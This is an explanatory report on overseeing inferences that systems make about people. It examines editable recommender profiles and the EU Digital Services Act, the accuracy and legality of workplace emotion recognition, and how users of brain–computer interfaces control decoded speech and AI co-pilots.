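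Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less, perhaps because people reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

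The answer to an overseer's third question, whether the reading is right, therefore depends on what the reading is supposed to describe. A system may correctly predict that Alice will reply to an infuriating post, but the app may still be wrong to list the post's subject among her interests.

### Profiles that people can read and edit

Some researchers have tried replacing the unlabelled numbers with a written profile. In a design that Ramos and colleagues published in 2024, one language model summarises a user's past reviews in a short text, and a second predicts from that text how she would rate an item such as a film. The user can read the profile and correct it.

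Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, reproduced the main results and then tested whether editing a user's profile changes the recommendations. They rewrote a romantic comedy fan's profile to make crime the favourite genre, and the model's internal representation of the profile changed.

The edit hardly changed the ranking. Mamie and van den Bergh had the model rate 330 items, divided equally among romance, action and crime. After the edit, predicted ratings rose by 0.086 points for crime and 0.059 for romance, a difference that chance could easily explain. Crime's share of the top 50 rose from 28 to 30 per cent.

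The reason becomes clear if we divide each predicted rating into three parts:

rating = user's general level + item's general level + match between the two

The profile explained nearly half of the variation in predicted ratings, but mostly by raising or lowering the predictions for every film. That leaves the order of the films unchanged, so only the match between profile and film can give two users different rankings. The match explained 16.1 per cent of the variation when the model saw descriptions of the films, and 4.1 per cent when it saw only titles. A user who edited her profile could therefore make the system treat her as a more generous reviewer, but could not get it to recommend more crime films.

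The internal representations could also have misled an overseer. On a map of the model's activations, profiles formed groups that looked like types of viewer. Mamie and van den Bergh compared these groups with the genre that dominated each user's reviews, for 1,500 users, and found that the two matched no better than chance. The groups reflected the wording of the profiles. A probe trained to read the dominant genre was 44.9% accurate, while always guessing the most common genre would have been 53.0% accurate.

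Changing the activations directly did not help either. When the researchers pushed them towards crime, a probe's estimate that the profile belonged to a crime fan rose from 0.064 to 1.000. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they had added the same difference that the probe measures. But the average rank of crime items barely moved, from 176.9 to 176.8 out of 330.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. The model learned to predict ratings for films that people had already chosen to watch, so its training data contained no mismatches between a person and a film. The version with descriptions did no better than chance at picking out a film that a user had liked from among 99 that she had never reviewed. A conventional system with unlabelled numbers, trained to rank, did far better. A readable profile might work with that kind of training, but they have not tested this.

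Their experiment tested a research system, so it provides little evidence about Your Algorithm, whose design Instagram has not described in detail. But it shows why a tester should check the ranking itself after an edit. In the research system, the profile text, predicted ratings and internal representation all changed, while the order of the films stayed nearly the same.

### The Digital Services Act

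European law requires platforms to provide some of these controls. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters that determine what their recommender systems show. Where a platform offers several options, users must be able to find them and switch between them easily. Article 38 obliges the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that this requirement covers advertisements, because recommender systems select those too.

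A list of main parameters describes the system in general. If a platform's terms state that viewing time affects the ranking, Alice does not know what the system inferred from her viewing time. The option without profiling is more useful to her, because she can switch to it and see what changes. But if that option is a chronological feed of accounts she follows, it will still reflect earlier profiling to some extent, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

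The best evidence that these articles have changed a product comes from the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta in October 2025 and ordered it to preserve a user's choice of feed and make the non-profiled option easy to find. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court also treated the resets as a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that the Act prohibits.

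Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, but about 4 per cent of them did not see the new version until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The ruling made the option easier to keep, but does not show how many people use it or how different their feeds are.

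The audits that the Act requires have not settled this either. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which accounting firms prepared and the platforms published in late 2024. For YouTube, the auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a setting and concluded that the setting had an influence, but did not report how large it was. For Facebook and Instagram, they checked that users could find and change the option. TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not determine whether the options had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the period. They reached a negative conclusion, while the other auditors, who wrote less about the limits of their evidence, reached positive ones. A paired-account test would have let all of them report the size of the effect.

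The effect on the public also depends on how many people switch. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch. *Agentic AI* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether the rules will change recommender systems beyond initial compliance.

The Commission's recent cases against the platforms rely more on other parts of the Act. In July 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta should make its recommender system less engagement-oriented. On 6 November it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that these findings rest on Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms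 to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, even if no user opens a settings page.

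## Judging whether an inferred emotion is correct

An inferred emotion has no agreed ground truth, meaning an independent fact against which someone could check it. When a recommender system predicts that Alice will watch a video, the provider soon learns whether she did. But if her employer's software infers from her face that she is frustrated, no later event will show whether it was right, because nobody else can observe what she felt. Developers still publish accuracy figures for emotion recognition, so an overseer has to find out what they compared the output with.

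### From a recording to a label

An emotion recognition system takes a recording of a person, or text, as input. From a face, it measures the positions of features such as the brows and the corners of the mouth. From a voice, it measures pitch, loudness and speed. A wearable device can add heart rate or sweating. From text, it uses the words. A model trained on labelled examples turns this input into a probability for each emotion on a fixed list. The system then displays the most probable emotion, or alerts a supervisor when a probability crosses a threshold.

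*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards language models, which bring general knowledge about the world. A model that accepts sound and images can process a whole clip, including what the speaker is talking about, and describe her emotion in words. Wu and colleagues still list the variability of emotion between people and contexts as one of the field's main challenges.

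A model that infers emotions can only choose from the categories it is given. *EmoS* (2026), a test set for such models, uses seven basic categories: anger, joy, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral. A model restricted to these cannot report that Alice is concentrating, so it may label her frown as anger.

### What an accuracy figure measures

Developers can record actors and label each recording with the emotion they asked the actor to portray. They can also ask outside annotators what the person in a recording seems to feel, or ask that person.

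A language model can also supply the labels. *MELT* (2025) used GPT-4o to relabel a collection of clips from the sitcom *Friends*. Speech models trained on the new labels worked better on other speech datasets, so the labels are useful for training. But they are GPT-4o's classifications of emotions that actors performed from a script, without any reports from the actors of what they felt.

Annotators' judgments of emotion depend on what they see and hear. For *EmoMM* (2026), annotators separately labeled the transcript, sound and video of 2,000 clips as negative, neutral or positive. The three labels for a clip sometimes conflicted, as they might if someone said "that's fine" in a flat voice.

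Accuracy is the share of recordings where the system's output matches the chosen label. Suppose Alice frowns at a contract during a video meeting. The annotators label the clip "anger", but she would have said she was concentrating. A system that outputs "anger" counts as correct under the annotators' label, even though it would be wrong under Alice's own.

A high score against annotators therefore may not mean much for the people in the recordings. If the system matches the annotators on a share *s* of clips, and the annotators match people's own reports on a share *r*, the system's agreement with those reports can lie anywhere between

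*s* + *r* − 1 and 1 − |*s* − *r*|

For *s* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.60, that is between 30 and 90 per cent. An overseer can find the actual figure only by collecting people's own reports.

Current models do not match human labels especially well either. *EmoS* tested Gemini-3 and Qwen-3-omni-flash on a pilot set, and both scored below 70 per cent on the seven categories, so it used three people to label each clip. Newer models may score higher, but that would only show that their labels agree more often with those of annotators.

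### Whether a face shows what someone feels

The classical view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made influential, holds that each basic emotion has a typical facial configuration. *When You're Smiling* explains that this view attributes departures from that configuration to other causes, such as cultural rules about what to show or efforts to suppress the expression. If this view is right, misreading a face is mainly a measurement problem that better models could reduce.

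The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this view in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* quotes her as saying that movements of the face and body "don't have inherent emotional meaning". She also says that people in the United States scowl only about 35 per cent of the time when they are angry. Even a perfect scowl detector would therefore miss anger about 65 per cent of the time. Tech Brew points out that it would also flag people who scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

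Actors also vary in the faces they make to portray an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were both moderately consistent and distinct from those for other emotions. People judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenario.

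In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), participants in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos and reported what they felt. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported experience very well, but individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things about the same video.

A simple model shows how both sides can be right. Suppose each person's expression is the sum of a response that everyone shares, with variance 1, and individual variation, with variance 9. The correlation between expression and shared response is

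one person: 1 / √(1 + 9) = 0.32

average of 100 people: 1 / √(1 + 9/100) = 0.96

Averaging over people removes most individual variation, but an employer who films only Alice can't do that. Filming her for longer removes only moment-to-moment variation. If her resting face looks stern, it will look stern in every recording. In *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), a manufacturing team lead described this problem. She said people took her for stoic or upset when she was happy, and she expected software to do the same.

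Other theories make the label less certain. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, tested the idea that facial movements reflect appraisals, which are a person's evaluations of an event. If so, Alice's frown might show that she has met an obstacle without showing whether she is angry or absorbed. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) argues that an emotion has an expression only if showing it to others was, on balance, beneficial in our evolutionary past. Jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive facial expression, so a camera would capture little evidence of them.

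The evidence for using faces to study how audiences react to a film is much stronger than the evidence for using them to tell a manager how one employee feels. The errors may also differ between groups. The Decoder mentions a study by Lauren Rhue in which emotion recognition software rated Black basketball players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. An overseer can check for this kind of bias without knowing what anyone felt, by comparing the average scores of groups with matched expressions.

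### Who has authority over the answer

A label such as "frustrated" can stand for several claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Example | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Alice frowned | The recording |
| Impression on others | Alice sounded impatient | Several listeners who do not know the system's output |
| Feeling | Alice was frustrated | Her own report at the time |
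| Cause | Alice is frustrated with her job | Her account, and evidence of what else was happening |
| Future action | Alice will resign | What she later does |

An employer who wants customers to hear a friendly voice needs to know how Alice sounds to other people, and she is a poor judge of that. But if a developer sells its software as a measure of feelings, testing it against annotators' impressions doesn't show that it measures them.

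A person's own report is the best available evidence of what they feel. They know what happened before the recording began and can use words that are not on the system's list of emotions. An insurance claims adjuster told Roemmich and colleagues that only some of his emotions at work were about work. He might be upset by bad news about a relative or the cancellation of a television character. Even if software correctly detected his sadness, his employer could still draw the wrong conclusion about its cause.

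Reports can also be wrong. People forget how they felt, and some have difficulty identifying their emotions, a trait known as alexithymia. The wording and timing of the question also affect the answer. The same claims adjuster felt angry and paranoid at the start of one week and very happy by the end of it, so a single question about his week would have missed both. Employees may also have good reasons to conceal their feelings. An immigration officer in the study said it was unsafe for officers to voice how they felt about changes at work.

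Roemmich and colleagues cite research in which leading emotion metrics did not match workers' own reports. The mismatch does not prove that the software was wrong every time, but it means an employer cannot use the software instead of asking workers how they feel. When the software and a worker disagree about what the worker feels, the overseer should normally accept the worker's account, provided she could give it promptly and without fear. If she could not, neither source is reliable, and the employer should not act against her based on either.

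### How many flags are correct

Even a system with good accuracy figures can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an employer uses one to look for distress among 1,000 workers, of whom 50 are distressed. With a sensitivity of 80 per cent, it flags 40 of the distressed workers. With a specificity of 90 per cent, it also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
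|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

About seven in ten flagged workers are not distressed, because only 5 per cent of all workers are distressed and the rest can be flagged by mistake. The system's overall accuracy is 89.5 per cent, lower than the 95 per cent that a system would achieve by never flagging anyone. To make half the flags correct at the same sensitivity, the developer would have to raise the specificity to about 95.8 per cent. If 20 per cent of the workers were distressed, two thirds of the flags would be correct without any change to the system.

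Repeated monitoring produces more false flags. If the system checks everyone weekly and its errors are independent, it will flag 65 per cent of the workers who are never distressed at least once in ten weeks. If the errors come from something stable, such as a stern resting face, it will flag the same people week after week, and a manager could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

These calculations are also valid only if the developer measured sensitivity and specificity against actual distress. If it used annotators' labels, 30 per cent is only the share of flags that annotators would agree with.

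A flag raises the probability that a worker is distressed from 5 to 30 per cent. That could justify offering every flagged worker a confidential conversation, but it is far too weak a basis for discipline.

How much the worker's answer should change the estimate depends on who asks. Suppose, using invented rates, that 95 per cent of workers who are not distressed say so when asked, and that 60 per cent of distressed workers also deny distress if a manager asks. Among the 135 flagged workers, 24 distressed workers and about 90 others then deny distress, so a denial lowers the probability that a worker is distressed only from 30 to 21 per cent. If only 20 per cent of distressed workers would deny it to a confidential counsellor, a denial lowers the probability to 8 per cent. An employer can improve the evidence by making it safer for workers to answer honestly. It may then be able to learn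 what it wanted to know from a confidential survey, without any monitoring. A social worker in the study by Roemmich and colleagues considered such surveys acceptable because she could choose what to share.

### What a flagged worker can show

A worker who disputes a flag can sometimes prove that the system misread the signal. If the employer kept the recording, it may show that she was squinting at the sun. Colleagues can confirm that the flagged expression is normal for her, and she may be able to document another cause, such as an illness. She can also ask what labels the developer used and how often flags are correct.

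An employee flagged as not calm at 10:42 last Tuesday cannot prove that she was calm. Her own statement is the only direct evidence, and her employer may discount it because she has an interest in denying the flag. An appeal procedure lets her dispute the flag with someone, but she would still have no other direct evidence to offer.

She may not want to share the evidence she does have. A healthcare aide told Roemmich and colleagues about a pregnant coworker whose employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients. The coworker had not disclosed her pregnancy but felt forced to do so to explain the readings. Her employer later told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. This is a second-hand account of one case, but the system may well have been right about her emotions, in which case greater accuracy would not have protected her.

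### How people adapt to the system

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 US workers in 2021. Six knew that their employers used emotion recognition. The researchers asked the other nine to imagine that existing workplace monitoring, such as cameras, could also detect emotions. The sample is too small to show how common any reaction is, but the six describe how such systems affect everyday work.

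One of them, a teacher, taught remotely while software analysed her face and voice, and the results counted towards her performance metrics. She controlled her expressions and lowered her voice so that the software would not infer stress or reveal that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan. A customer service representative received prompts to smile more when the software rated her as not "perky" enough. Such workers perform emotional labour, producing or suppressing displays of emotion as part of their job. Some also managed their displays of emotion to keep their feelings private.

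*Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Andalibi, *Interactions*, 2025) summarises interviews with 14 job seekers who had been through job interviews that used emotion recognition. They worried about having to display emotions that felt unnatural but that the system might read positively, and feared that women would be expected to smile more. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews and focus groups with 19 people with disabilities. Participants perceived AI hiring interviews as discriminatory, partly because the interviews favour normative characteristics. They also felt that the interviews widened the gap between what employers and applicants know.

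Once a teacher manages her face for the camera, the recording mainly shows how well she can control it, so the inference becomes a worse measure of what she feels. A system tested on people who had no reason to perform may therefore be much less accurate in a workplace. An employer could see scores rise after introducing the software and conclude that morale had improved, when staff had only learned which expressions to show.

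Monitoring may also cause the distress that an employer hopes to detect. One worker told Roemmich and colleagues that the software drained her, and another described constant worry. In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed survey answers from 395 US adults. About 32 per cent saw no benefit to themselves from emotion recognition at work. Others thought it might improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but had many concerns, and some expected to conform or quit. These were mostly expectations about hypothetical uses, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the interviews with monitored workers.

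### The EU's rules

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. One of the Act's recitals cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability. It adds that workers and students are particularly vulnerable because of the imbalance of power.

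The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which is data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that biometric data includes keystrokes and that the ban also covers recruitment and probation. The table applies the guidelines to some typical uses.

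| Use | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Webcam software labels an employee "angry" | Banned |
| A video interview system scores an applicant's excitement from her voice | Banned |
| Software infers an employee's mood from the wording of her emails | Not covered, because text is not biometric |
| A camera detects that a driver is tired | Not covered, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | Not covered unless the system infers an emotion |
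| A call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | Not covered, because customers are not workers |

The exceptions are narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout, and that therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent fraud or protect property. A system that monitored all employees' faces or voices for distress would therefore probably be illegal in the EU.

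It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as predicting from an employee's face that she is about to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that it does, because the article mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as including intentions, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition where the ban does not apply have had to inform the people exposed to it. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, they must do so by the first exposure, for example with a sign where cameras capture faces. The same update says they risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of global turnover. Giving notice does not legalise a banned use. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*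 describes a draft under which the duty also covers later analysis of recordings. A caller who hears such a notice learns that a system is inferring her emotions, but not what it inferred.

Emotion recognition systems outside the ban are also classified as high-risk under the Act and face further requirements. These would have applied from August 2026, but a law amending the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and is separate from the pending proposal to amend the GDPR. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, it rolled back nothing already in force, so the workplace ban still stands.

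### Prohibition as an alternative to oversight

A ban on inferring emotions has a considerable advantage when nobody can establish whether an inference is true. The worker does not have to find out what the software inferred about her, prove what she felt or reveal a pregnancy. An inspector only has to show that the software infers emotions from faces or voices, which is much easier than checking whether the inferences are correct. Employers cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, because the guidelines treat the two alike.

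The alternative is to examine each system separately. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority did this with Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had breached the GDPR and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. Regulators could therefore act against such systems under data protection law before the ban, but only after investigating and weighing the interests in the particular case.

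Consent offers little protection at work. A call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that employees had to sign a document accepting camera tracking to keep their jobs, and that a coworker who did not sign had to leave.

The case for a ban depends partly on what one thinks is wrong with the technology. If the main problem is inaccuracy, legislators should be willing to lift the ban when someone shows that a system works. Corvite and colleagues argue that some harms would remain even then. An accurate system would give an employer more power over a worker who wants to hide her disagreement, so on this view better technology strengthens the case for a ban. This argument is stronger for general monitoring of employees, who can rarely refuse it, than for systems that protect the person they monitor. The manufacturing team lead, despite her worries, thought that detecting fatigue could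 prevent accidents with dangerous machinery.

Someone still has to discover that an employer is breaking the ban, and many workers do not know whether their employers use emotion recognition. Andalibi argues that the ban should extend to other settings, such as healthcare, where she thinks emotion recognition could reduce patients' influence over their own care.

Employers can also infer emotions without analysing a face or voice. NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* reports that call duration, the type of inquiry and the notes agents typed were among the strongest predictors of agents' stress after a call. Such records could help a call centre schedule breaks. But if a system uses what agents wrote rather than how they typed, the ban probably does not cover it, and a worker it wrongly labels as stressed has no better way to prove how she felt.

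## Controlling what a brain–computer interface decodes and acts on

People who speak through a brain–computer interface can often tell when the decoder is wrong because they know which word they were trying to say. A worker whom software labels as frustrated has no comparable proof of an error. But interface users may see a decoded word only when other people hear it, or notice a wrong movement only after a robotic arm has made it. Their control therefore depends on where the design lets them intervene before the output takes effect.

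### From neural activity to a sentence

The fullest record of such a device in everyday use comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. The user, whom they call T15, is a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. It works in five steps:

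1. While he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recording into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English and for silence.
3. A language model finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000, and a screen displays them as he goes.
4. When he stops, the system processes the whole sentence again, and a large language model ranks the candidate versions. The words on the screen can change at this point.
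5. He can correct the text, rate it, and have a synthetic voice read it aloud or send it to his computer.

T15 sees one sentence. He does not see the rejected candidates or how close they came to winning.

The language model settles what the signal leaves open. In simplified form, the system scores each candidate by

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right measures how well the recording fits the words, and the second measures how common the words are in ordinary language. Suppose a user tries to say "I can't come". The fit to the recording is 0.6 for "can't" and 0.4 for "can", but the language model gives "can't" a probability of 0.25 in this sentence and "can" 0.75. The scores are 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for "can't" and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for "can", so the screen shows "I can come" even though the recording fits "can't" better.

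In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) compare this use of a language model to autocorrect and defend it. They argue that decoding from the brain alone is so inaccurate that a language model brings the output much closer to what the user means. That is probably true on average, but the remaining errors read as fluent sentences. T15 rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a listener could not have guessed which part was wrong.

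When T15 repeated sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. In his own conversations, only he knew what he had meant to say. He rated 53.3 per cent of 183,060 sentences as entirely correct, corrected another 12.9 per cent and left 26.1 per cent as "mostly correct". The rest were wrong. An overseer who saw only the 99.2 per cent figure would greatly overestimate how often his sentences came out as he intended.

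### Where the user can intervene

The earliest point of control is switching decoding on. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that a user needs a reliable "go-signal", or the device might voice a passing thought. T15 turns his cursor decoder on by looking at a button, which takes between half a second and a second. His speech decoder runs continuously and responds when it detects an attempt to speak. Automatic detection saves time but makes mistakes. Sankaran and colleagues cite a system that detected 98 per cent of attempted words, so its user would have to repeat about one in fifty.

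Designers can also limit what the system decodes, for example by training it to respond only when the user tries to move their mouth. This takes more effort from the user and is often slower. When the participant T15 voiced test sentences as best he could, the decoder was over 99 per cent accurate at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent.

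Previewing lets the user read a sentence before anyone hears it. Maslen and Rainey expected that devices for continuous speech would lack the drafting stage that text messages have. T15's device has one, because the synthetic voice speaks only after the text is final. With the newer decoder, the final processing takes about 1.2 seconds for a sentence of under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for a longer one. The other person has to wait for this processing and then for T15 to read the sentence.

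After previewing the text, the user can confirm or reject it. Once the output has taken effect, she can only try to undo it. She can delete a word from a draft in a few seconds, but she cannot undo a spoken insult or a spilled cup of coffee. *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* warns that even with a good system for retraction, listeners may take an erroneous sentence as the user's own. Maslen and Rainey therefore recommend a veto that stops speech midway. A veto doesn't slow the user down until she needs it, but it often comes too late. At T15's average of 56 words a minute, a device that spoke each word immediately would say another word while he looked at the stop button.

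### Confirming each word or each sentence

Suppose a decoder gets each word right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that a ten-word sentence is entirely right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

These figures are close to T15's experience. His sentences averaged about 10.7 words, and 53.3 per cent of them were decoded fully correctly. If errors were independent, that would imply a word accuracy of about 94 per cent.

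To compare ways of catching the errors, suppose each word and each confirmation takes one second. If the user confirms every word and repeats the wrong ones, she needs 1/0.95 attempts per word on average, so ten words take 10 × 2 / 0.95 ≈ 21 seconds. If she confirms only the whole sentence and repeats all of it when it contains an error, she needs an average of 1/0.60 attempts of 11 seconds each, or about 18 seconds. If she confirms the whole sentence but replaces only the wrong words, at five seconds per replacement, she needs an average of 11 + 0.5 × 5 = 13.5 seconds.

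| Procedure | 10 words, 95% accuracy | 20 words, 95% accuracy | 10 words, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 10 s, but 40% of sentences contain an error | 20 s, but 64% contain an error | 10 s, but 10% contain an error |
| Confirm each word | 21 s | 42 s | 20 s |
| Confirm the sentence, repeat all of it if wrong | 18 s | 59 s | 12 s |
| Confirm the sentence, replace wrong words | 13.5 s | 26 s | 11.5 s |

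Confirming the sentence and replacing the wrong words is the fastest procedure that catches errors, and T15's interface works roughly this way. Confirming each word makes sense if the user's sentences are long and she has no practical way to select and replace a single word. But a language model uses later words to correct earlier ones, and a user who fixes each word as it appears loses those corrections. Real errors tend to cluster, so more sentences may be entirely right than the formula predicts, but those with errors will need more repair.

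Confirmation needs its own reliable channel, and T15 confirms with his eyes. If he had to confirm through a decoder that misread one answer in twenty, about 3.4 per cent of the ten-word sentences he accepted would still contain an error, and the system would discard one correct sentence in twenty.

Users may reasonably want different settings for different occasions. Sankaran and colleagues recommend letting each user choose between speed and accuracy, and give legal testimony as a case where accuracy should come first. When telling a joke at dinner, a user may prefer speech that comes on time with a wrong word over correct speech that comes four seconds later.

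### Decoding inner speech

A device that decodes attempted speech might also pick up words that the user only thinks. In 2023, Sankaran and colleagues considered this unlikely for devices that record from motor and sensory areas. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues tested this with four people who had electrodes in their motor cortex, including T15. They found that imagining a word produced a pattern of activity similar to the one produced by trying to say it, but usually weaker.

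Three of the participants then imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a decoder worked in real time. Kunz and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the three participants' rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, the rate ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. All three preferred imagining speech to attempting it because imagining took less effort.

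In these tests the participants meant the device to decode their inner speech. The researchers also looked for unintended decoding:

- They ran a decoder trained only on attempted speech on recordings of inner speech. For all three participants, its output matched the imagined sentences better than chance.
- One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. From a speech area of her brain, a decoder could partly recover the sequence while she waited. It could not do so when she memorised a single arrow or a line drawing, so she had probably been repeating "up, right, up" to herself.
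- Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The numbers that a decoder extracted tended to rise during the count.
- Participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the text was gibberish.

A decoder can therefore recover some private inner speech, particularly when people use words to remember or count. Kunz and colleagues could not decode intelligible sentences from free thought. They withheld the text decoded in the film-quotation test, partly because they did not know whether it reflected what the participants were thinking and partly to protect the participants' privacy. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, told Michigan Public (2025) that such research makes our brains "more transparent" and that protections lag behind it.

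The researchers tested two safeguards. For devices that decode attempted speech, they trained a decoder on both attempted and inner speech, labelling all inner speech as silence. It decoded attempted speech as well as before and produced very little from inner speech. This is possible because attempting to speak also shifts the overall level of brain activity, even in a participant who could move only his eyes. The researchers tested this safeguard only on recordings and have yet to show that it works while someone is using the device.

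For devices that decode inner speech, researchers tried an imagined password, a chosen keyword that the user had to think to unlock the system. In real-time tests with one participant, the system correctly recognised whether the keyword was present 98.75 per cent of the time, or one mistake in 80 trials. At that rate, a system that made 100 such judgements a day would make about one mistake a day. The number of trials was small, so the true accuracy could be as low as 93 per cent, which would mean about seven mistakes a day.

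Both safeguards restrict what the system outputs, but the electrodes still record the inner speech. Anyone with the stored recordings could train a different decoder on them. T15's device saves his data by default, and the researchers use it to train new decoders. He can switch on a privacy mode, which puts a red border around the screen and stops the system from saving anything. This protects inner speech better than a decoder trained not to output it.

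### Sharing control with an AI system

When a device controls movement, software can fill in far more than an uncertain word. *NI-ACT* (2026) contrasts two designs. With continuous control, the user directs every part of the movement, which preserves her authority but requires decoding a lot of information from a noisy signal. With goal decoding, the system infers what she wants to reach and a planner produces the movement. She then has to communicate only one decision instead of hundreds, but if the system infers the wrong goal, the arm will move smoothly towards the wrong object.

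UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system in which an AI "co-pilot" helps infer the user's goal. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the co-pilot let a paralysed participant reach cursor targets 3.9 times as fast. The participant could not move blocks with a robotic arm without the co-pilot, but succeeded 93 per cent of the time with it.

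This is a large benefit, but the success rate does not show how much of the choice came from the participant. If few targets are plausible, a co-pilot could succeed often with little information from the brain. A tester could measure this by feeding the co-pilot a brain recording from another session and counting how often it still reaches the right target. The tester could also ask the participant to choose a target that the co-pilot would predict to be unlikely.

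Average accuracy can also hide which intentions a system cannot carry out. Suppose a decoder is meant to distinguish ten objects. It always recognises eight of them but responds identically to the other two, a glass of water and a cup of hot coffee, and picks between them at random. Its accuracy is 90 per cent. Combining several readings before acting removes most random errors, but no number of readings will reveal which drink the user wants.

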